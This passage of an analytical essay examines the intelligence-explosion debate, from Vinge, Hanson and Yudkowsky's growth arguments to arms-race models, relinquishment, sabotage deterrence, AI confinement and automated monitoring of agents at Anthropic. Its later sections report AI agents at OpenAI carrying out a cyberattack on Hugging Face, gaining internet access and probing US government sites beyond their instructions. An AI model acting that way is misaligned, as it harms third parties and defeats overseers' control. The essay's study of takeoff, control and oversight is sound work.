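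This is a difficulty for Vinge because his argument from simulation mostly supports weak superhumanity, while the profound changes he predicted depend on the strong kind. To get from weak to strong, fast human-like minds have to discover how to build better minds. The dog comparison tells us little about whether they would, because dogs can't study dog brains at any speed, whereas people already study intelligence and sometimes make progress. A fast researcher would presumably make the same progress sooner, at least in the parts of the work that consist of thinking.

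### The engineer who becomes 1% smarter

In his 1998 comment, Hanson described the scenario he thought was behind much of the excitement. In this scenario, a single engineer works on redesigning itself to be 1% smarter. Being smarter lets it finish every mental task faster, and each further 1% gain is as hard as the last, so its intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

Suppose that the first step takes a month and each later step takes 1/1.01 as long as the one before. Then all the steps, however many there are, fit within 1/(1 − 1/1.01) = 101 months. If each step also requires 1% more work than the one before, the extra work cancels the extra intelligence, and every step takes a month. If each step requires 2% more work, every step takes about 1% longer than the last.

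| Work needed for each new 1% gain | Time for the first doubling of intelligence | Time for the second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| The same as before | 50 months | 25 months |
| 1% more than before | 70 months | 70 months |
| 2% more than before | 100 months | 198 months |

A small difference in how quickly the work gets harder therefore decides between a runaway, steady growth and a slowdown. A simple equation covers all three cases:

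dI/dt = cIᵖ

Here I is the machine's intelligence as a multiple of its starting level, c sets the initial pace, and p measures how strongly intelligence affects its own growth. If the work needed for each percentage gain rises in proportion to Iᵈ, then p = 2 − d. For the three engineers, p is 2, 1 and almost 0, respectively.

- When p is below 1, intelligence keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. At p = 0 the graph is a straight line.
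- When p equals 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time.
- When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation reaches infinity at time 1/((p − 1)c). With p = 2 and c = 1% a month, that is 100 months, close to the 101 months of the step-by-step version.

No real machine would become infinitely intelligent, because heat, materials or slow experiments would limit it at some point and the equation would stop applying. The important question is how intelligent it would become before then. Whether people could keep up also depends on c as well as p. A machine that doubles its intelligence every week is growing only exponentially, but no committee could keep up with it. If c is tiny, even a machine with p above 1 might take centuries to do anything alarming.

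The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, shows how much the speed of self-improvement depends on the kind of growth. If intelligence grew exponentially, doubling every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model that Bostrom published in 2014, growth is faster than exponential. Intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

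### Easy gains and slow economies

Hanson's main objection was that improvements get harder to make, because people make the easiest ones first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers get better with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century without accelerating. For decades, computers had made engineers much more capable without speeding up Moore's law. Hanson's explanation was that "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

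Hanson also doubted that faster thinking means faster progress. Economic growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had since become vastly faster without much change in growth. Finney replied that computers might not matter until their total power rivalled that of all human brains, which he expected within a few decades. Hanson answered that even if computers then dominated the economy, their power was doubling only about every two years, which might be too slow for what Vinge described.

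Yudkowsky had offered a more dramatic version. If human-equivalent computers take two years to double the speed of computers, the faster ones need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. The endless series of doublings would take only four years in total (2 + 1 + ½ + …). Hanson pointed out that doubling the number of people in computer research would not halve the time to the next doubling of computer speed, so nobody should expect doubling the researchers' speed to do so. Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario was unrealistic and said he had meant it as an illustration of feedback. Damien Sullivan observed that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and he saw no reason for this loop to become explosive rather than exponential, which in the equation would mean p rising above 1.

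In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) asked what it would take for the whole economy to grow as fast as computing power. He argued that a new technology can speed up the whole economy only if it raises the return on the worst project that anyone still thinks worth funding, so it must improve almost every form of capital. A single cheap input would not be enough. Free electricity generation, for example, would make little difference in the short term, because consumers pay mostly for delivery.

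His model makes the condition precise. With a standard assumption about people's attitude to risk, it reduces to

A = (ρ − n)/(i − s)

where A is the total yearly return on the worst funded project, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, n is population growth, s is the share of capital devoted to making more capital, and i is the share of a project's return that its investors keep. His figures for 1995 were ρ = 3%, n = 1.4%, i = 50% (which he admitted was somewhat arbitrary) and s = 34%, and they give a return of 10%. If s rose to 49%, the required return would be 160%. Very fast growth is therefore possible, but only if technology offers enough projects that pay so well. By extending the slow rise in savings since 1750, Hanson estimated that the economy might reach this fast mode around 2150. Hanson also told the list that he had not ruled out a singularity.

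The model assumes that future investors will be about as patient and cautious as people are now, which is doubtful if machines come to own capital. Economic growth is also the wrong measure of the danger, because a laboratory could build a machine that nobody can control long before the machine affects growth statistics. Finney made a similar point in 1998, when he suggested that new ideas might leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them.

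### More's surge and Chislenko's giraffe

More first questioned the assumption that superintelligence would follow human-level AI "quickly and almost automatically". He thought that speeding up a human-level machine would probably produce weak superhumanity without much trouble, but the machine would still have a limited imagination, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and have to run experiments and wait for the results. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not used it to produce anything smarter. One fast machine might do no better than a community of people who divided the work.

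Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity." He thought great improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. He also expected superintelligent machines to need people's cooperation, which would slow their effect on the world.

His point about experiments is the strongest of these. If a fraction f of the work runs s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job runs 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. Suppose a researcher starts thinking a thousand times faster, but the experiments, which took a tenth of the original time, run no faster. The project then finishes only about ten times sooner. Thorstad uses the same reasoning, taken from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, to argue that a single bottleneck that is hard to remove can slow the whole process of self-improvement.

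The argument based on cognitive scientists is weaker. There were few of them, they had worked for only a few decades, and nobody could copy the best one a million times. More himself granted that millions of fast machines working together would bring impressive improvements, but he still expected no sudden break.

Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, was suspicious of the trends themselves. The world's population grew hyperbolically for a time, which is the p = 2 case, and then its growth slowed. People turned to energy use, which also slowed, then to expansion into space, and finally to computer memory and speed. Chislenko thought people always pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because it is the hottest trend, and then see all of history as preparation for it. He recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every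 five years. He also doubted that hardware would be enough, since programmers who could already model the intelligence of a small insect would get "a lot of very fast insects" from a million times more speed and memory.

Thorstad's account of population growth supports Chislenko. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The example shows that a good fit to past data is weak evidence that growth will continue. It doesn't show where growth in machine intelligence would stop, which might be well below the human level or far above it.

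### Vinge's replies and his bets

Vinge agreed with Chislenko about the psychology of trends, but thought computer hardware was worth watching anyway, because powerful computers, unlike energy use, might plausibly lead to superhuman minds.

Vinge's reply to More included Murphy's Counterpoint, an argument against his own view. In it, the effectiveness of software, S, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Vinge called his wording "a bungle" because he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software. If people design the hardware and improve it by a fixed percentage each year, S rises by a fixed amount each year. But if machines design the hardware, and its yearly percentage gain is proportional to S, then S grows exponentially. On that assumption, the Counterpoint would prevent a runaway of the p = 2 kind but not fast exponential growth.

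Vinge expected animal-like systems to appear within ten or fifteen years if the Singularity was coming. People would have to accept some unpredictability, but he noted that they had trusted animals with their lives before, and mentioned Lassie. The leading AI systems are now networks that developers train, so the change he described has happened, though a little later than he expected. By his own test, this counts against the Counterpoint.

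On 15 September 1998 he ranked the possibilities as if he were betting on them, a practice he called "really foolish":

1. A very hard takeoff, arising from huge numbers of small networked computers.
2. No Singularity, because people never get beyond conventional software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", in which human society and its machines gradually become one superhuman organism.

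The two outcomes he thought most likely were the most abrupt takeoff and no takeoff at all. He gave no probabilities, so he may not have thought a very hard takeoff was more likely than not. He expected Metaman to bring a very gentle takeoff, and recalled a man at a 1982 AI conference who believed this takeoff had happened centuries ago.

### The argument resumed in 2008

In 1998 Hanson remarked that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person on the list willing to defend explosive growth. Ten years later the two debated it at length on a blog, and their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI's very rapid self-improvement.

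Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood where computing was heading better than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small group of AIs should do any better.

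Yudkowsky answered that it depends on how quickly a competitor can use its output to make further progress. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. The argument has some merit, since better software did not change the brains of Engelbart's engineers, whereas an AI that improves itself changes the mind doing the work. But it doesn't answer Hanson's point about small insights, which an AI would also have to collect. In a 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky treated the question as one about the returns on reinvested thinking and called it an open problem.

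Thorstad's recent criticism is mostly about those returns. He argues that the claim is extraordinary and needs equally strong evidence. David Chalmers, a philosopher who defended the idea of an intelligence explosion in 2010, had argued that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was that Turing could design a computer, while an average person could not. Thorstad objects that this is one case from the beginning of a field, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but worse at designing machines.

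He also presents evidence that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, and by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. To keep Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, the semiconductor industry had to make up for an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity.

The semiconductor figures can also support the other side. Over those 43 years, doubling every two years multiplied the number of transistors on a chip about three million times. If the effort needed rose only eighteen-fold, each 1% gain made the next one about 0.2% harder, well below the 1% at which the runaway stops. Unlike human researchers, machines could perhaps multiply their numbers three million times. If machines did the research, and their useful effort grew in step with the chips they ran on,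 p would be about 1.8.

That calculation assumes that a machine with twice the hardware does twice as much useful research, and Thorstad gives reasons to doubt this too. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. The pattern is close to Murphy's Counterpoint. But how bad the pattern is depends on the unit of measurement. Players measure skill at chess and Go by Elo rating, and a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one at any level of play. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Nobody has shown which unit best matches the ability to design AI.

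### Evidence from AI research itself

Good's fourth step has begun in a limited sense, because AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed ways to track this and published its own figures in September 2026. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), describes the method. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Its AI, Claude, then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation. Claude led about 26% of the research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude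 was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it ran none of it entirely on its own.

Claude's growing share of the work does not measure how much faster research has become. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would run only about 1.35 times faster, though help with the other tasks would add to that. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast.

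Outsiders have found this hard to check. The evaluation group METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

Research also requires judgement about what to try next, and the models have improved at this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The same article reports METR's finding that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared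 with every seven months previously.

Doubling times would get shorter in an explosion with p above 1, but they would also get shorter when companies spend much more on computers and staff. Shortening doubling times therefore don't show that AI is causing its own acceleration.

If progress kept speeding up as machines took over the work, without a matching rise in spending, that would be evidence of an intelligence explosion. The evidence so far shows that the feedback loop exists and has become stronger, but the value of p is still uncertain.

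### The record of the forecasts

In 1962 Good guessed that his ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he called it "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Both forecasts failed. Vinge knew that earlier enthusiasts had been disappointed, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that they had spent thirty years promising such machines within the next thirty. To keep himself from moving the date, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

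By December 2026 the earlier limit of Vinge's range had long passed and the later one was about four years away. Machines outdo people at a growing number of intellectual tasks, but in August 2026 none of the AI research that Anthropic measured was yet run entirely by Claude. Vinge could still be right. His range was also much better than Good's date of 1978, partly because Vinge tied it to measured progress in hardware. Good offered his date "for what it is worth" and gave no reason for it.

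Good's failed forecasts don't settle whether an intelligence explosion will happen, because they were about when the process would begin, not how fast it would go afterwards.

### What speed does to control

The example of the engineer who becomes 1% smarter also shows why people might not see a hard takeoff coming. After two years, the engineer is 31% more intelligent if its work never gets harder, 27% if the work gets 1% harder at each step, and 24% if it gets 2% harder. Nobody measures intelligence accurately enough to tell these three cases apart. Yet in the first case the engineer is on course for a runaway in month 101, while in the third it will take another six years to reach double its original ability.

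Suppose a government or a company needs six months to recognise a problem and agree on what to do. With the second engineer, the machine is about 6% more intelligent by the time they act. With the first, the delay does equally little harm at the beginning. But six months before the end, the machine is 17 times as intelligent as at the start, and a decision that takes another six months comes too late to affect anything.

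In a 2005 talk, Vinge made the same distinction. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff, in which many people could watch events and offer advice. He compared a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it might be beyond any rational planning. Even a soft takeoff doesn't guarantee control, since people can waste the extra time.

Speed is a further problem when each generation of machines helps to build the next. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company on a future in which AI fully improves itself and only computing power limits the pace. Rare faults might then compound across generations, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Engineers with a year between generations could study each model before using it to make another, but with only a week they would have to rely on the machines' own tests.

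Anthropic already relies on machines for most of the monitoring of its AI agents. According to IT之家, the agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 before it took effect. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week for closer inspection, but only the 50 or so most urgent go to a person.

This leaves the premise possible but unproven. The most extreme versions, in which the transition takes days, require p to stay above 1 through many rounds and every bottleneck to be overcome, and nobody has shown that either condition holds. A much milder explosion could still be too fast for human oversight. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the philosophical critics, similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that AI could credibly improve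 itself enough in a short time to matter for safety.

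## Whether competition makes the technology impossible to stop

Vinge thought that nobody could really choose not to build a machine that improves faster than people can follow. In his 1993 paper, he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government in the world understood the threat and was terrified of it. Every advance in automation gives its owner an edge over competitors, so forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

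The argument is persuasive largely because each step is small. A company that automates its warehouse outcompetes one that doesn't, and the same is later true of its accounts department and its research laboratory. Each step is profitable, and nobody has to decide to build a superintelligence. To stop the process, someone would have to forbid one particular step, even though it would look much like the one before it.

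Even so, the argument works only if three further things are true, and Vinge did not defend any of them:

- So many rivals can do the work that they will never all agree to stop.
- A rival who breaks an agreement can hide the work until it is too late to respond.
- Whoever gets there first expects to gain more than the danger costs them.

Vinge also argued about whether people can prevent the Singularity, but how long they can delay it may matter more for control. If a ban held for thirty years and then collapsed, Vinge would have been right, but researchers would have had thirty more years to learn how to control the machines. He acknowledged that because people start the process, they can arrange the initial conditions to make a bad outcome less likely, although it might not be clear which changes would help.

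### Drexler's leading force

Drexler had reached a similar conclusion about assemblers in 1986. In *Engines of Creation* he called whoever develops them first the "leading force", and he expected a government or a group of governments to control it. Others would develop assemblers later, and some might be careless or hostile. To stop them all, the leader would have to police every laboratory in the world, and Drexler thought policing strict enough to succeed would be about as dangerous as what it prevented. He wanted the leader to use its head start to prepare defences, including the "active shields" he proposed against runaway replicators.

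Drexler returned to the race in *Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book with two co-authors. The chapter that the Foresight Institute has online as *Policy and Prospects* includes a scenario in which Japan leads, Europe is second and the United States is catching up through its size and its skill with software. Military programmes begin, some of them secret, and the strategists who play through the possibilities "come away shaken". Another chapter, also online there as *Safety, Accidents and Abuse*, advises readers to assume that someone, somewhere, will escape regulation and arms control. This is a reasonable assumption for molecular machines, because a cube a thousandth of a millimetre across has room for millions of components, and a few such cubes could serve as a large laboratory.

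Drexler's version leaves more to human choice than Vinge's. The leading force has the technology to itself for a period, and what it does with that time matters a great deal. In Vinge's version the winner may gain nothing, because Vinge did not believe a superhuman machine would be anyone's tool.

### Nuclear and biological weapons as a test

Governments have several times tried to stop a weapon that gave its owner an obvious advantage. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, reviewed this history in his Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). After Hiroshima, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others proposed that nations hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. This led to the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946 but which was never adopted. Joy cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who blamed the plan's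 failure on its sanctions but thought Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it even without them. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The number of rivals doesn't by itself determine whether they will show restraint. Only two rivals really mattered in 1946, and they still failed to reach an agreement. Yet eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine states have nuclear weapons, though many others have the industry to build them. Restraint can spread just as an arms race can, because a country whose neighbours have no bomb has less reason to want one. A crude calculation that treats each government's decision as independent would have predicted worse. If each rival has a 95% chance of keeping a ban, the chance that all of them keep it is 86% with three rivals but only 8% with fifty.

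Secret development is a more serious problem. Joy pointed out that nuclear tests and radioactivity had made nuclear weapons easier to monitor. Biological weapons leave fewer traces. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system, and then secretly ran a large weapons programme for about two decades.

In 1993 it was reasonable to imagine a superintelligence emerging from an ordinary laboratory, which would have been at least as hard to find as one making germ weapons. Today the strongest AI systems come from enormous data centres. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, and that inspectors could keep track of the specialised chips inside them. This makes AI closer to uranium than to germs in how easily it can be detected, but only while building the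 best systems takes that much hardware.

The strongest evidence against Vinge comes from 1969, when the United States unilaterally gave up biological weapons. According to Joy, the Americans realised that these weapons would take an enormous effort to create but that others could then easily copy them, so winning the race would have armed their enemies. A competitive advantage is a reason to build something only if it outweighs the danger, and here the leading country decided that it did not.

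A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence. Each values the present peace at 80, winning with the machine under control at 100, and seeing its rival win at 20. If either state loses control of a machine, both get 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The numbers are invented, and the table gives the average result for a state making the choice.

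| Chance that the builder loses control | Rival holds back: hold back | Rival holds back: race | Rival races: hold back | Rival races: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 95 | 19 | 57 |
| 30% | 80 | 70 | 14 | 42 |

If the chance of losing control is 5%, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both states race and get 57 each, though they could have had 80 each by holding back. This is the situation Vinge described. At 30%, a state still does better to race if its rival races, but it does better to hold back if its rival does too. The switch happens at 20%, above which the problem is mostly one of trust. At 30%, a state should race only if it thinks the chance that its rival is secretly racing is more than about 26%.

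Vinge's argument is therefore weakest when governments believe his warnings, because a government that thinks a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool has little reason to want to build it first. Governments might still race because they disbelieve him or can't tell which step is the last safe one. Hendrycks and colleagues add a less rational reason, which is that officials in a race might accept a more than 10% risk of destruction because defeat seems just as bad. They compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

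### Vinge's race to the final hours

In his 1998 replies, Vinge agreed with Sandberg that even weapons of mass destruction would probably do little to slow technical progress, but he thought a hard takeoff during an arms race would be "really deadly". In his scenario, two nations each have a military programme to build a superhuman mind, and both are convinced that the first to succeed wins permanently. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race ends up "telescoping down to final hours where very big chances are taken". Vinge thought this might be an extinction event.

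The desperation comes from the speed of the takeoff. If the machines' abilities double every two years, a laboratory that stops for a week of safety tests ends up less than 1% weaker than an equal rival that doesn't. If they double every day, the same week leaves it 128 times weaker, which could decide the race. Sandberg doubted that one owner could dominate everyone else, but the scenario only requires both sides to believe that one could.

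Better spying can also make things worse here. In the model, a side that learns its rival has held back no longer has a reason to race, but a side that learns its rival is about to finish has an overwhelming one. Spying and inspection therefore help most when they begin early, before either side has much to discover.

### Joy's case for giving up the research

Joy had designed microprocessors and helped create the programming language Java, so few readers could dismiss him as an enemy of technology. His *Wired* essay concerned genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. The worst weapons of the twentieth century came from government laboratories, but companies were developing these technologies for profit. Nuclear weapons require mined uranium, whereas the new technologies rely on ideas that anyone can copy. Joy also feared machines and organisms that reproduce themselves, because they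 could spread a single mistake without limit.

He thought defensive shields would be about as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant restricting the development of the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Enforcing this would require inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and in companies that want to protect their secrets. Scientists would also need a code of ethics and the courage to report colleagues who broke it.

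Joy noticed that competition is not the only thing that keeps a project going. After Germany surrendered in 1945, some physicists working on the atomic bomb thought they should perhaps stop. Oppenheimer argued for continuing so that the United Nations would be founded with knowledge of atomic weapons. Joy found this strange and suspected that the real reason was momentum, since the first test was nearly ready. If he was right, removing a rival may not be enough to stop a race.

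Max More replied within weeks, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought relinquishment had practically no chance of working, because six billion people would not all agree to give up technologies that offer huge medical and military benefits. The world had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He considered partial relinquishment worse than none, because responsible people would obey it and "those full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition" would not. He concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster while also working on defences.

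More also objected to relinquishment on ethical grounds. Billions of people suffer from diseases that the new technologies might cure, and he called death from ageing a "serial extinction" that people accept only because they are used to it. He wrote that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved the odds of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge and progress above mere survival. Someone could agree with More about the facts and still reject that judgement.

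His practical argument is better, but he leaves out that nuclear weapons spread slowly and to few countries, and that the delay was valuable. In the model above, his advice to speed up is sound if a rival is already racing, but a state that announces it will race gives a hesitant rival a reason to do the same.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose conversation had first alarmed Joy, took a position between the two. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) defended Joy against people who thought his scenarios were technically impossible, and agreed that some research should stop. But he objected to giving up whole fields. Nanotechnology, for example, consisted of many projects with different goals, all following a general trend towards smaller parts, rather than one central effort. He argued that abandoning such work would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations" and would drive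 the research underground, where terrorists might gain a monopoly on the expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the wild.

The argument that a ban would drive research underground depends on banned work continuing at much the same pace. But a secret project can't publish, recruit openly or sell anything to pay for itself. A small group might still develop replicators or germs in secret, but it would struggle to hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. Kurzweil was right that a narrow ban has fewer drawbacks than a broad one. However, a narrow ban needs a clear definition of what is banned, and it is much easier to tell whether a machine can copy itself than whether an AI system is one step away from superintelligence.

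Joy, More and Kurzweil all assumed that the technologies would arrive roughly on schedule unless someone deliberately stopped them. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) questioned this assumption. In 1974 experts predicted that the United States would have 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it ended up with about 100. Technical problems, protests, regulation and competition from gas and coal had all limited construction. Genetically modified food had also looked unstoppable, but within a few years it met boycotts and lawsuits. One company earned less than a million dollars from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the corn contaminated other crops.

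These cases show that an advance can promise an economic advantage and still fail to spread, which counts against Vinge's claim that the advantage is too compelling to refuse. But such advances were often only partly held back. Joy noted that more than half of the world's soybeans already contained genes from other forms of life. Protesters and regulators also had years to react, and shoppers could refuse to buy the food. Customers could not stop a machine this way if it first became dangerous inside its maker's laboratory.

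### Prohibition, sabotage and lawsuits

Campaigners have since revived Joy's idea in a narrower form. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. The prohibition would not cover other AI research, so it avoids most of More's ethical objection. But the statement is very short and doesn't explain who would enforce the ban or how.

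Hendrycks and colleagues had argued earlier that year that a voluntary moratorium would fail. Armies want the dangerous abilities that would trigger a moratorium, such as hacking, and without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of secret work. They proposed deterrence instead. If one state seemed close to dominance, or to losing control of its AI, rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying and quietly corrupting the training process, then move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. The researchers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the great powers' position.

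The proposal starts from the rivalry Vinge described but reaches the opposite conclusion. A state that fears coming second can sabotage the leader's project instead of speeding up its own, and the leader can't easily protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars.

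The paper's historical example is less encouraging than its theory. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Sabotage also requires a state to notice the dangerous project in time and to attack the right target without starting a war. It would be of little use in the final hours of Vinge's scenario. The paper presents the standoff as a way to gain time for inspections, not as an arrangement expected to last for decades.

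Other opponents have turned to the courts. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported that month. They are using California's laws against unfair business practices to try to block further development of the most advanced models. Their evidence includes warnings from the companies' own leaders. If they won, the court would stop several of the strongest competitors at once, which no single company can do, but it could not stop a laboratory in China.

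### A company that stopped

OpenAI has twice interrupted its own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company said it paused because its AI agents had carried out a cyberattack on the startup Hugging Face, and because early signs suggested that a coming model might cross its own threshold for critical hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the August announcement came with a new rule requiring staff to stop a training run unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that a warning is a false alarm.

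The second pause went further. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Around the same time, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company's agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI then delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

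These events count against the strongest reading of Vinge. A leading company saw a danger and stopped, despite fierce competition and without any law requiring it to. But the second pause lasted only 11 days. If AI's abilities double every four months, as METR found for the length of tasks AI can complete, a rival that keeps working would gain about 6% in 11 days, but would become eight times as capable in a year. A company's willingness to pause for 11 days is therefore weak evidence that it would pause for a year.

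Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic believed its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might call for a pause. All the leading companies had signed a letter on "pacing" the technology, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause with competitors in September. The article added that agreement might be difficult.

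Both times, OpenAI stopped so that it could continue more safely. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published by OpenAI, has a section titled "Resuming frontier training with stronger defenses". Stopping for repairs doesn't test Vinge's prediction that nobody could forbid the work for good. It does show that visible accidents can change a builder's estimate of the danger. In the model, that change moves a state from the first row of the table to the second. Accidents can have this effect only if they come early and are small enough to survive.

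Condon reported that in September President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers. But Trump then said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. A country with a large lead can usually pause for a while and still be first, but Trump treated any pause as a risk to the lead.

OpenAI has since asked for rules that would apply to every laboratory, because a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground. On 1 December ai-today.org summarised the company's plan in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI left open the exact threshold and how a laboratory would pass the first check. The companies would have to agree on both, and each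 would need some way to know that the others were complying.

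## Confinement and machines that only advise

If builders cannot agree to stop developing superhuman machines, they might still agree to confine them. According to Vinge, Drexler thought people could keep such machines within "rules or physical confinement" and so examine and use their results safely. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution".

A company that followed this plan would keep the machine off every network. Its engineers might ask for a better battery, receive a design, and study it for months before anyone built one. Good's plan required a docile machine, but under this one the engineers would be safe even if the machine were hostile, as long as it stayed confined and they understood what they were building.

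### What Drexler proposed

Vinge's summary only partly fits the book he cited. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his 1986 book, Drexler (2006) wanted walls mainly for replicators. He wrote that simple replicators "will have no intelligence" and that containing them seemed "no great challenge". His sealed laboratories would let out information but no devices, and a new design would go through a public safety review before anyone made it outside. Vinge describes a similar arrangement, but Drexler's walls enclose the devices under test and leave the designer, whether a person or a machine, outside.

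Drexler had a different plan for thinking machines: to make them "law-abiding citizens". He thought engineers could make them reliable through redundancy, and illustrated this with a suspension bridge that needs five cables. Each cable breaks about once a year and takes a day to replace. With one spare cable the bridge lasts about ten years, and with five spares more than ten million. An AI system could similarly have many parts that propose ideas and many others that criticise them, including some that reject actions on ethical grounds, like a conscience. He added that the parts should have different designs, because spare cables don't help if they all share the same flaw.

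He concluded that people could make AI systems trustworthy, "at least by human standards". The systems would think a million times faster than people and so have "more time for second thoughts". They did not all have to be trustworthy, because those that were could help people plan precautions against the rest.

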